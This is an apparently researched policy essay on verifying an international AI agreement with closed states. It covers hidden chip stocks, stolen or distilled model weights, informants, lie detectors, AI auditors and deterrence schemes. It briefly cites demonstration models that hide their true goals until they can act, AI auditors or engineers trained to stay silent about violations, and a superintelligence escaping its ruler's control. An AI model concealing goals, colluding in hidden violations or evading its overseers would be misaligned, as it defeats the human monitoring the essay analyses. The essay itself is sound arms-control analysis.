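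An AI-entrenched state with similar AI agents could run a secret research programme with far fewer people. That would leave fewer names for a watch list, fewer people to interview and fewer who might defect.

But the agents need chips. If each of 30,000 agents writes 50 tokens a second using a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, as in the earlier example, they would need about 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Chips usually work less efficiently when they produce text, and agents also have to read, so a few thousand is more realistic. That is far above MIRI's limit of 16, but 5,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 9 megawatts even with Huawei's current chips, so a satellite analyst would probably not notice the building.

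The agents' experiments would need more chips. In Anthropic's scenario of fully self-improving AI, only compute limits how fast it improves, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants the world to have an AI pause button*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* finds that automated research might produce much better algorithms, but that developers could not fully use them until they had more compute, unless they directed the research at small-scale methods. As AI takes over research, monitors will therefore learn more from tracking chips and less from watching people.

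AI research on declared chips might be easier to check than human research, because an agent's work passes through a computer as text that the operator can store, while a scientist's thoughts can't be inspected. Anthropic already screens every action its agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Inspectors could sample the records inside the sealed facility that Cankaya proposes. They would then have to decide whether a piece of code was forbidden AI research or ordinary software development, which can look much alike.

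Barnett mentions the simpler check of confirming that chips run only approved models. This works only if the approved models cannot do dangerous research themselves. He therefore argues that governments should act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. If Anthropic's figures are a guide, someone may train such a model soon.

### Stolen and copied models

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett a small cluster can run it once someone has stolen the weights. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a thief could run a model of that size without exceeding MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips. If the model could do AI research, a few groups of chips, each within the limit, might be enough to start improving it.

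The state that trained a model could secretly keep a copy of its weights. Developers routinely save many copies during training and spread them across many chips, so officials could keep one before inspectors arrived and then delete the rest in front of them. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem. Even an honest government could not prove that it had kept no copy. Once a dangerous model existed, he would want inspectors to monitor inference as well as training and to watch for anyone smuggling the weights out, though they might already be gone by then.

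Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, is slower than theft but requires no break-in. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token. A team could train an existing open model with 30 billion weights on ten billion tokens of a better model's answers for about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do this in just over three days, and the run would be well below the size at which MIRI's draft requires approval.

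Collecting the answers would be hard to distinguish from normal use. Ten billion tokens spread across a thousand customer accounts is ten million per account, which is not unusual for a business.

Distillation also helps explain why capable models quickly become cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year for a fixed level of capability, depending on the task. Better hardware and pricing decisions account for some of this, but developers also use extra computation in training to make smaller models that need less computation per answer. If a stolen model is too large for a hidden cluster, a smaller successor might therefore still fit.

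A halt would reduce the problem, because there would be no new, better models to steal or copy. Under an agreement that let AI keep improving, such as Plan A, the models worth stealing would improve too. Plan A would keep the weights secret even from most researchers.

### Would it help to publish everything?

Under Plan A, anyone could see nearly everything an AI researcher can, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works for the AI evaluation group METR, argues that this would make rules "almost trivial" to verify. Researchers at rival companies would have the expertise to spot violations and a motive to report them. They could also discover dangers that nobody had thought to ask about.

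Outside evaluators currently see much less and can publish less still. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. It also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Even in an open country, then, evaluators and a willing company still disagree about what the public may see.

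The same information could help a cheating state. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute developers needed to reach a given capability varied by a factor of up to 61, and concluded that a meaningful part of the efficiency gains was proprietary. If publication closed a gap that large, a covert project with 10,000 chips could do what previously took it 610,000. Most gaps are smaller, but even a fivefold gain would help the project more than most smuggling operations would.

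AI also makes published research easier to use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Plan A would publish the code along with the ideas, so a covert project might need few human experts to copy the research.

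One critic in the discussion on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed the reverse of Plan A. Only researchers with security clearances would learn about advanced methods, and sharing them without permission would be a serious crime. China and the United States would each keep officials and researchers in the other's laboratories at all times. This would keep discoveries away from other countries and criminals, but either government could still use a very efficient method in secret. Another participant objected that the public would find it harder to judge the risks of AI.

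A more basic weakness of publication is that a closed state can choose what to disclose. A government could publish everything from its commercial laboratories and nothing from a military one, while reading everything its rivals released. Foreign researchers could check the published work thoroughly without learning anything about the military research.

How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, the open projects would use the same discoveries as a covert one and have far more chips, so they should stay ahead. Under a halt, complying states could not use the discoveries, so each published efficiency gain would mainly benefit a cheating state.

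## Would people inside still be able to tell?

Someone who works on a secret AI project knows what its computers are for, which a satellite photograph or a chip count can't show. Western governments understood the Soviet biological weapons programme only after insiders such as Pasechnik and Alibek described it. American intelligence officials still think nothing can replace a well-placed human source, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2025). The source doesn't have to be senior. One former official said the CIA most wanted to recruit the code clerk in a Chinese embassy, not the ambassador. In a covert AI project, a technician who could see which jobs the chips were running might be as useful.

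### Inspection by the people

In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), Seymour Melman proposed enlisting whole populations as informants. His study found gaps in physical inspection, partly because missile makers could often build guidance systems from ordinary electronic parts. But a large weapons programme needed a large workforce. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 big missiles, enough to devastate a major country, would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work, and he thought one defector could reveal the whole effort. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) described a similar approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

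Under Melman's scheme, citizens would have a legal duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. Inspectors would use radio, television and newspapers to explain what suspicious work looked like, and people would write to them by ordinary post. The inspectors would also keep mailing themselves test letters from all over the country, so they could detect interference if any went missing. They would protect informants and help them move abroad. According to Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to add a tax-free reward of a million dollars, paid by the accused government.

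Melman's colleague William Evan tested the idea with opinion polls in six democracies. The share of people who said they would report someone secretly trying to make forbidden weapons ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. Scientists and engineers were more willing to do so than the general public. But Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, pointed out that the question referred only to "someone" in the country, so people may not have imagined informing on their own government.

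Melman had no such polls from the Soviet Union and doubted that anyone could interpret them. Answers would mean little unless people could hold their own political opinions, act on them and criticise the government without serious reprisal. Without those conditions, he wrote, inspectors would have to do almost all the work themselves. Nikita Khrushchev nevertheless said in 1960 that he would sign such a proposal "at any time". A closed state might say the same today, because it would risk little by granting a right that its citizens were afraid to use.

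Portnoy argued that the scheme could work only if enough people were willing to report violations, had a safe way to do so, and could recognise a violation. The inspectorate also had to be able to tell true reports from false ones. A closed state could undermine all four conditions.

Test letters would show whether the post office delivered mail to the inspectors, but not whether the police had opened a citizen's letter first or used a camera near the postbox to identify the sender. Secrecy would also keep many workers from realising they had anything to report. Portnoy cited an American negotiator who described a Soviet system in which even high officials knew only part of what was happening.

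False reports might be a regime's easiest weapon. Even without sabotage, an inspectorate would have many reports to sift. The European Commission on Human Rights received more than 4,600 applications between 1953 and 1970, and only about 18 cases went on to a higher body. A government hiding a violation could use AI to write thousands of detailed, plausible accusations and bury the real one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, would have disregarded all anonymous reports to keep out hoaxes, but in a closed state anonymous reports might be the only honest ones anyone dared to send.

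Rotblat argued that if nearly every other country had accepted citizen reporting, a dictator like Saddam Hussein would have to accept it too, along with monitoring offices on his territory, or face sanctions as a suspected cheat. This might work against a state that needs foreign trade and has few powerful allies, but the argument is less convincing for a state strong enough to be one of the main parties to an AI agreement.

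### Talking to outsiders

Without a formal reporting scheme, informants have to deal with foreign intelligence agencies, which is dangerous even without modern AI. From 2010 to 2012 China killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA sources, according to a New York Times report summarised in DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017). One was shot dead in front of colleagues as a warning. American investigators disagreed about whether to blame a traitor inside the CIA, a hacked communication system or careless work. Suspicion centred on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, but some former officials thought betrayal and hacking had both contributed, according to Small Wars Journal.

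If either explanation is right, one failure exposed many sources at once. By 2013, the CIA and the FBI had concluded that China could no longer identify American agents, but the CIA still had to rebuild a network that had taken years to create.

AI makes contact riskier because it lets a security service search old recordings. Beijing is thought to have more than a million surveillance cameras. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer, told The Washington Post that China could discover a meeting days or months later by running camera footage through AI. A spy therefore has to avoid mistakes during the meeting and, in his words, "forever after". Firstpost's *Russia, China, Pakistan hunting down CIA sources* describes rival services using facial recognition, biometric scans and AI to track CIA officers' movements.

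The CIA's recruitment of foreign sources has fallen by double-digit percentages since 2019, one former official said. Surveillance is only part of the reason, since the pandemic also kept officers from meeting people. A senior official claimed in the same report that human intelligence on China had "greatly improved". The exact recruitment figures are secret, and outsiders can't tell which official is right.

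The best-developed case for optimism is *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Once every government can cheaply analyse satellite images and intercepted messages, the advantage will come from secrets that only people can supply. Sources could also help agencies recognise fakes. If a government generated ten false telephone calls for every real one, an agent might know which calls had taken place. And if AI made electronic messages untrustworthy, spies could go back to leaving each other hidden notes.

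Mulligan also thinks surveillance has limits. A spy who leaves a memory card inside a discarded paper cup looks much like anyone else who litters, and no security service can investigate them all. But it can investigate every cup that a known intelligence officer drops, so officers will need better cover. Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the Pentagon is planning a network of officers who would pose as businesspeople, though the Pentagon denies it. A regime that admitted few foreign businesspeople could watch them all.

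Mulligan explains why a human source would be valuable, but not how likely anyone would be to have one. Scarcity can make each source more valuable to a spy agency, but verifying an agreement requires a reasonable chance that somebody in the right place will talk. The agency must also persuade other governments that the source is telling the truth, and publishing the evidence could get the source killed. Mulligan warns that sources can now use AI to invent convincing intelligence, including forged documents, so other governments would have good reason to be sceptical.

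Spy agencies may also put honest whistleblowers at greater risk. In September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said publicly that information held by Chinese AI and chip companies could count as intelligence, according to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026). Such remarks give a government an excuse to treat any engineer who contacts treaty inspectors as an American spy.

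### How many people would know?

A regime can also reduce the number of possible informants by giving their jobs to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how loyal AI systems could free a ruler from that dependence by replacing soldiers, civil servants and eventually the ruler's closest allies. These systems could also develop weapons without human workers who might report it.

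Forethought is describing AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can do physical work. The number of people who know about a project could fall well before such AI and robots exist. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, and they expect automation to make human witnesses a less reliable safeguard. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August 2026, which suggests that such automation has begun.

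A simple calculation shows how much the number of insiders could matter. If *n* people know about a project, and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for that year is

P(secret) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose each person who knows about the project has a 0.02% chance of exposing it in a given year. The project then has about a 37% chance of staying secret for the year if 5,000 people know about it, and about a 96% chance if 200 do. The table also shows the effect of surveillance that makes each person ten times less likely to talk.

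| People who know | Chance of secrecy if each has a 0.02% chance of exposing it | Chance of secrecy if each has a 0.002% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 96% | 99.6% |

All these chances are invented, because nobody knows how often people expose such projects. In this example, cutting the staff to 200 protects the secret somewhat better than the surveillance does, and a regime that did both would face little risk of exposure by its own employees.

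The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to speak, which is doubtful. A public execution could frighten everyone at once, while a split in the leadership could lead many people to talk. Suppose that in half of all years nobody dares to speak, and in the other half each person has a 0.04% chance of exposing the project. The average is still 0.02%, but a project with 5,000 insiders now has a 57% chance of staying secret for a year instead of 37%. A large workforce may therefore offer less protection than the formula suggests.

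### Builders, suppliers and rivals

Replacing the researchers would still leave other people who knew something. Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about an undeclared data centre, including builders, maintenance workers, guards, chip and electricity suppliers, accountants and the officials who ordered it. An unusual hiding place can add more people to this list. For example, a state that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work.

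Many of these people would know too little to recognise a violation. An electrician who wires a secret data centre may think it is an ordinary one, and a guard may know only that the building is important. But the electrician can still report the address and the size of the power supply, which inspectors could compare with the state's declarations. The builders also still know where the site is after they move to other jobs.

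Senior people would know far more, and they might have stronger reasons to defect. If AI can eventually replace even a ruler's closest allies, as Forethought expects, some of those allies may foresee this. They could reveal a covert project in exchange for foreign support in a power struggle or a safe life abroad. A ruler would probably watch them closely because of this risk.

Others might talk because the project scared them. Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI are uneasy about it, and that some consider rivalry between countries trivial compared with the danger to humanity. Such people could see reporting a violation of an AI agreement as protecting their own country, which would make reporting easier to justify than ordinary spying.

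*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Machines don't feel loyalty or fear punishment, so a regime can't control them as it controls people, and automation would also leave many citizens jobless and resentful. This is a reason to doubt the regime's stability, but it doesn't mean outsiders would learn its secrets, because the unemployed citizens who may be angry enough to talk would no longer work where the secrets are kept.

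A ruler who distrusted his AI systems would still have to confide in some people. Mulligan gives the example of an emergency off-switch for an AI, whose existence and workings a government would want to hide from that AI. The same distrust might lead a ruler to keep human supervisors in a covert project, and any of them could become an informant.

### Protection abroad

Rewards and asylum are the only proposed substitutes for a free society's whistleblowers that governments could offer today without new technology. The US financial regulator awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, according to Baker and colleagues. Governments could promise similar sums, and refugee status, to anyone who proved that a state was breaking an AI agreement. The CIA already publishes videos in Mandarin that explain how to contact it anonymously. It says people in China are watching them despite censorship,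 and that similar videos have brought in contacts from Russia.

A foreign government can protect informants only if they can reach it. Portnoy could not see how anyone would deliver a reward, or guarantee an informant's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. Relatives who stayed behind would also be at risk. Offers from abroad would therefore mainly help diplomats, businesspeople and scientists whom the regime still allowed to travel. The regime could choose these travelers for their loyalty or keep their families at home.

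Baker and colleagues propose a way round part of this problem. The agreement would require each state to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building secured by the other side. Every visit would last the same time, so an employee who reported something would not stand out. The employees could also check their state's declarations about their own work. If the state sent impostors, the inspectors might notice that they lacked the expected knowledge, or an impostor might confess.

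Such visits need no advanced equipment and would give frightened people a private place to speak. They would still depend on the regime sending the right people, and on those people believing that what they said would stay secret. A closed state that refused to let foreigners into its data centres might accept visits limited to a few agreed questions, but it would probably exclude staff from its military and security projects, who would be the most likely to know about a violation.

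### Lie detectors

If officials could not lie convincingly, inspectors could ask them whether they knew of a covert project. Mulligan cites an AI model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, using facial movements, gaze and head position. He expects it would be less accurate in the field. Officials, who would have much more at stake than laboratory volunteers, could also practise against it.

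Even a detector with 98% accuracy could flag more honest people than liars. Suppose inspectors questioned 5,000 officials, 50 of whom were hiding a covert project, and the detector was equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers. It would flag 49 of the liars, but also 99 honest people. About two-thirds of those flagged would be innocent, so a positive result could justify further investigation but not an accusation. If the state had no covert project at all, the detector would still flag about 100 people.

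A perfect lie detector would still fail against someone who believed a false statement. A regime could keep some officials uninformed, as the Soviet Union did, and send only those officials to the inspectors. A ruler could also tell his subordinates to hide the details from him. Inspectors would have to insist on questioning particular people, including those who controlled the chips and the budget.

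The same machine would be more useful to the regime. Its security service could regularly ask every employee of a covert project whether they had thought of leaking, and transfer or imprison anyone who failed. At 98% accuracy, the machine would wrongly flag about 100 of 5,000 loyal employees, which a ruthless government could tolerate more easily than inspectors could. The service could also test whether people returning from the private visits that Baker and colleagues propose had reported anything. Employees who expected that question would probably say nothing to the inspectors.

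For this reason, Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors. By contrast, a follow-up post to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* calls lie detectors a possible "silver bullet" for finding covert projects and favours developing them faster, provided the work is open enough to prevent any one company or government from capturing the technology. Openness might stop one government from having the only lie detector, but it would not stop a closed state from copying the design and using it on its own citizens. A treaty could restrict that use, but outsiders would then have to verify what happened in the regime's interrogation rooms.

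### AI auditors as witnesses

The AI Futures Project's other "silver bullet" is an AI auditor that protects privacy. Like the AI inspectors in Cankaya's sealed facility, it would read a state's confidential records and reveal only the answer to an agreed question. AI systems can already read code and documents, and some of the necessary secure hardware exists, but nobody has built an auditor that two rival governments both trust.

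Trust would be hard to establish because a developer can give an AI system hidden loyalties. Forethought says researchers have built demonstration models that conceal their true goals until they can act on them, and it expects such loyalties to be very hard to detect. Each government could bring its own AI auditor and investigate when the auditors disagree. But an auditor can judge only the records it receives, so it would not come across an undeclared building by chance, as an electrician or a guard might.

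Baker and colleagues mention a more direct replacement for human informants. An agreement could require developers to train their AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and might talk, though in an AI-entrenched state they could be a handful of trusted specialists.

AI informants would also be more likely than human ones to all fail together. Among 5,000 people on a covert project, a few may be braver or angrier than the rest, and one may be enough to expose it. But 30,000 copies of the same model would all have the same training, so a state that had taught one copy to keep quiet would probably have silenced them all.

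## Would cheating be found before it mattered?

Other governments can tolerate a covert project for a while if it moves slowly enough. How long they have to find it depends mostly on how many chips the project uses and on what everyone else does in the meantime.

### How much could stay hidden?

Two groups have published estimates of how many chips would escape a serious search. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's figure of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents is one author's guess and isn't based on a model. It covers chips that states hide before the agreement and gaming cards bought in bulk and modified for AI, though the author thinks monitors would easily notice the bulk buying. It assumes that monitors would catch nearly every chip made after the agreement, so the hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out.

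The range is too wide to be useful for planning. At the speeds given earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and 500,000 would take about two months.

The AI Futures Project modelled a more specific case, in which China starts diverting chips a year before a Plan A deal and the United States carries out the plan's tracking measures competently. According to a reader who quoted the team's supplement on covert projects, China would hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A reply pointed out that this figure doesn't allow for the chance that somebody discovers the chips later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who worked on the scenario, rounds this to 98.5% of chips found and 1.5% lost.

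The two estimates are closer as shares of the world's chips than as numbers of chips. The institute's guess is between 0.04% and 2.2% of the world total at the end of 2025, which was about 23 million H100-equivalents. Plan A's deal begins around the end of the decade, when the world total in the scenario is roughly 200 million, so a similar share is a much larger number of chips.

Neither estimate comes from an actual search. The closest thing to a test is chip smuggling. The publicly alleged cases that Epoch AI counted add up to about 1.3% of the world's 2025 chip stock, near the top of the AI Futures Project's range. But those smugglers did not have to evade treaty inspectors, who might have found many of the chips. A regime with its own chip factories could start diverting chips five years before a deal rather than one year before. I would treat 1.4% as a reasonable upper figure for China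 under a well-run agreement, but as too low for the closed state.

The best time to look hard for cheating is probably before the agreement starts. *Timely exposure of a secret project* (Hermans, Hamers and colleagues) models a contest between an investigator who chooses which activities to watch and an opponent who schedules them. The opponent does best by starting each activity as late as possible. A covert AI project can delay hiring and training, but it has to divert its first chips before inspectors count them.

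### How fast would a hidden project move?

According to the AI Futures Project, ten times less compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, so that progress feeds on itself. If the same relationship holds at other scales, a project with *r* times less compute than a leading company is slower by a factor of

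6^(log₁₀ *r*)

In a discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), one of the plan's authors said that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. With that figure, the formula gives a factor of 14.

| Compute compared with a leading company | Time to do one year of its work | Range |
|---|---|---|
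| 10 times less | 6 years | 3.5 to 8 years |
| 30 times less | 14 years | 6 to 22 years |
| 100 times less | 36 years | 12 to 64 years |

One reader of the scenario could not see why its covert project needed more than ten years for work that a racing company would finish in about one. The middle row explains the difference, and also why the team is fairly relaxed about covert projects. The team gives a covert project about a 10% chance of secretly reaching AI that outdoes top human experts before 2040, and thinks the deal is about five times as likely to dissolve or badly degrade by then.

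A slow project also gives monitors more chances to find it. If they had a 10% chance each year, they would find a 14-year project 77% of the time and a six-year project 47% of the time. The hidden chips would also wear out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute knows of no good estimate of how long this takes, but if chips lasted five years, a 14-year project would have to replace its whole stock at least twice. Each replacement would require diverting more chips past any inspectors at the factory.

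Most of this reassurance depends on the factor of six, which nobody has observed because no intelligence explosion has happened. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

The calculation also assumes that the covert project uses much the same methods as everyone else, only with fewer chips. One reader objected that, by his estimate of what a brain does, 1.5 million H100s can do at least as much arithmetic as a million human brains, so a project that learned to build AI more like a brain might not need more chips. Another participant replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That record is fair evidence about what human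 researchers can find, but weaker evidence about what thousands of AI researchers might find.

A covert project could get around the problem faster by stealing a model. Plan A predicts that monitoring inference will stop such a project from using the legal models for AI research, but this monitoring doesn't help once the weights are on hidden chips. In the scenario, both sides quickly become confident that they can prevent theft, and they resume building larger models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question whether anyone could know so early that theft was preventable.

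### What if everyone else has stopped?

Three years of secret work at a fourteenth of normal speed would produce about as much progress as a leading company makes in two and a half months. The resulting model would be out of date if the honest states had kept improving their AI, but slightly better than any other if they had halted. After 14 years of secret work, the lead over states that had halted would be a year, which could be decisive near an intelligence explosion.

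This is one of the main arguments for Plan A over a complete halt, since under Plan A a covert project has to catch up with AI projects that are still advancing. In its discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project adds that new algorithms spread to covert projects but new chips don't, which is why the plan gets most of its progress from chips and limits algorithmic progress. A reader asked what would stop a covert project from reinventing the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to use. As far as I can see, the only obstacle would be having fewer chips to test them on.

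But in the mid-2030s Plan A pauses the open projects at the level of top human experts, and from then on the covert project gains on them every year. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason to finish the work the pause is meant to allow within a decade or two.

Some participants in the debate think a halt is safer because a successful cheater would have fewer chips and robots to use. A secret model would need new factories to build an army, and satellites would see them. Under Plan A, the factories, robots and data centres would already exist, and a capable enough model might take them over. Which argument is better depends on what the model is for, because under a halt it could break into foreign computer networks without building anything, but it could not occupy a country that way.

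Under a halt, the honest states also would not know what a covert project could have achieved. To find out, the international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project, limited to the number of chips they thought a cheat might have. The author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is ambivalent about this. It resembles the practice attacks that companies pay for to test their security, but it also means doing the research that the treaty exists to prevent. The exercise would also mislead the authorities if they guessed the number of hidden chips wrongly.

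### What would an alarm prove?

Detection is rarely a photograph of the forbidden thing. It is more often a discrepancy in the chip records, an odd power reading or a report from a source who may be lying. Suppose that other governments start with a 10% suspicion that a state is cheating. Their monitoring has a 60% chance of raising an alarm if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of cheating after an alarm:

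P(cheating | alarm) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

If the alarm stays silent, the probability is

P(cheating | silence) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such states, 100 cheat and 900 are honest. The alarm goes off for 60 of the cheaters and 45 of the honest states, so a government that punished a state after every alarm would punish an honest one 43% of the time. The absence of an alarm only lowers the probability that a state is cheating from 10% to about 4.5%.

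A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability from 57% to 94%, which is a good reason to have several kinds of monitoring. But if a satellite analyst looks at a building because of the chip records, and then uses those records to interpret ambiguous cooling equipment, the two sources aren't independent and the second report adds little.

Closed states make the arithmetic worse because their obstruction is poor evidence of cheating. Suppose an open country would turn inspectors away from a suspicious site 90% of the time if it were cheating and 5% of the time if it weren't. A refusal would then raise the estimated probability of cheating from 10% to 67%. A regime that hides everything might refuse 90% of the time when guilty and 70% of the time when innocent, so a refusal would raise the same 10% estimate to only 12.5%. American officials who took Saddam Hussein's obstruction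 as proof that he was cheating were in effect reasoning as if Iraq were an open country.

All of these numbers are invented. The 60% is the hardest to replace with a real one because of Katz's objection about undiscovered violations. The 5% is easier, since governments could run the equipment for a few years in countries they trust and count the false alarms.

### When does cheating pay?

Let *p* be the probability that others catch and punish a violation in time, *L* the loss that the punishment would inflict, and *G* the gain from getting away with it. Cheating is a bad bet if

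*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating, the chance of catching it in time, *p*, has to be above 50% to deter a ruler. If the ruler values a decisive lead in AI ten times as much as avoiding the worst punishment others would impose, *p* has to be above 91%. No monitoring system described so far could guarantee detection at that rate in a closed state.

Plan A is more optimistic because it expects that a covert project would probably fail even if nobody punished it. It puts the chance that such a project stays secret and also moves fast enough at under 10%, and concludes that the strategy would not be worth trying. I think this overlooks that a project which is too slow but never discovered uses up only some chips and electricity. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 20% chance of being caught and a 70% chance of failing undetected. Ignoring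 running costs, the punishment must then be at least half as bad as success is good to deter it. If the chance of being caught were 90%, the punishment would only need to be one-ninth as bad as success is good.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing the United States might be a goal in itself, so China could sign, cheat and come out ahead even if its covert project failed. But signing would slow the United States whether or not China cheated. A state might sign insincerely for that reason, and the objection would matter more if the state expected the deal to collapse and wanted a head start when it did.

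Fear of AI ought to reduce the gain from cheating. A ruler who believes that a superintelligence would probably escape his control has little reason to build one in secret, with fewer safety researchers and no outside advice. This is the most hopeful consideration about a regime that already runs its police on AI and would be among the first victims of an AI rebellion. But even if two governments fear AI enough to agree on a strict limit, each could still see an advantage in going slightly past it.

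### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, argued in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?*, that a government tempted to cheat worries about what others will do to it, and that being found out is not a punishment in itself. A state that enters an agreement must therefore be able to respond to a violation politically as well as militarily. In the formula above, *p* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that anyone acts on it. If monitors catch 60% of violations but governments respond to only half of those, *p* falls to 30%, and the punishment has to be three and a half times as large to have the same effect.

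The precedents are not encouraging, since neither the Soviet Union nor North Korea gave up its programme when others exposed it. In several of the hypothetical failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works but the officials in charge talk themselves out of acting.

Sanctions are the easiest response to agree on. They would hurt a regime that imports its chips, because a covert project that can't replace broken chips gradually loses computing power. A regime with its own factories, farms and energy would lose some trade, but most of the harm would fall on its citizens, whose discontent doesn't threaten the ruler in an AI-entrenched state. Sanctions also take years to work, so they are much more useful against a slow covert project than a fast one.

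The other parties could match the violation by dropping their own limits and resuming development. This threat is credible because they would be acting in their own interest and would need nobody's permission. It could also work quickly. On the AI Futures Project's figures, a leading company with its old chips could make up three years of secret progress in under three months. But it would need to have kept its chips and staff, which a strict halt might not allow, and idle chips make rivals nervous. The larger drawback is that if the danger is an AI that nobody can control, matching brings it closer. A regime might therefore calculate that its rivals were too frightened of AI to carry out the threat.

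Sabotage lies between these measures and war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on it, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under this theory, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face sabotage by its rivals, ranging from quietly degrading a training run to physical damage. Sabotage requires less proof than a formal accusation, and the saboteur may never have to admit it. But the saboteur does need to know where the chips are. Customs records that show chips are missing may justify suspicion of a state, but they don't reveal the chips' location. A covert project would also probably keep its computers off the internet.

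If an AI-entrenched regime housed its covert project in the same building as the systems that run its police, an attack on the project would look like an attempt to bring down the government. Relying on sabotage would also make the regime even less willing to admit the inspectors who might find the site.

The last resort is force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post describes "verification at gunpoint", in which leaders who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone warn a state that refuses monitoring that they are prepared to destroy its AI infrastructure, even if it would see this as grounds for military retaliation. The threat makes sense given that belief, and Scher and colleagues designed their agreement for a world in which leaders take the danger that seriously. The threat is much less credible from a leader who sees only a 57% chance that the other state is cheating.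 Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could answer with nuclear weapons. A leader who attacked a nuclear power on that evidence would accept a 43% chance of starting a war over a violation that never happened.

Matching seems to me the most believable of the four threats against a nuclear-armed, self-sufficient regime. Sabotage comes second if others can find the site. Governments would certainly impose sanctions, but the regime could live with them. It would fear force if it expected anyone to use it. None of these threats would help much if the covert project succeeded before others found it, because the regime might then have AI that could defend it against all four.

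### Holding each other's data centres hostage

Plan A tries to make punishment credible by arranging it beforehand. Under its proposal for "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. Either side could then destroy the other's computers without attacking its homeland.

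This might suit two countries that use AI mainly for business. A closed, AI-entrenched state would be moving the AI that its police, administration and perhaps army depend on to a place where a foreign rival could switch it off. That would be a very strong deterrent, but the regime would be very unlikely to accept it, and would presumably ask to exempt its security systems.

The most detailed criticism is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The tinder is the computing power that Plan A lets the world accumulate while it restricts software progress. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought assumes each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A violator could also use every published method that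 the governments had banned.

This is nearly the same rule that makes the covert project so slow. If a shortage of chips gives the honest states 14 years, an abundance of them would let a violator move much faster. Under Plan A, monitors might have years to find hidden chips but only days to notice that someone was misusing the declared ones. One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* thought the speeds were exaggerated, because some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result, take the same time however many computers are available. The violator would therefore probably need more than a day, but even two months would leave the monitors little time.

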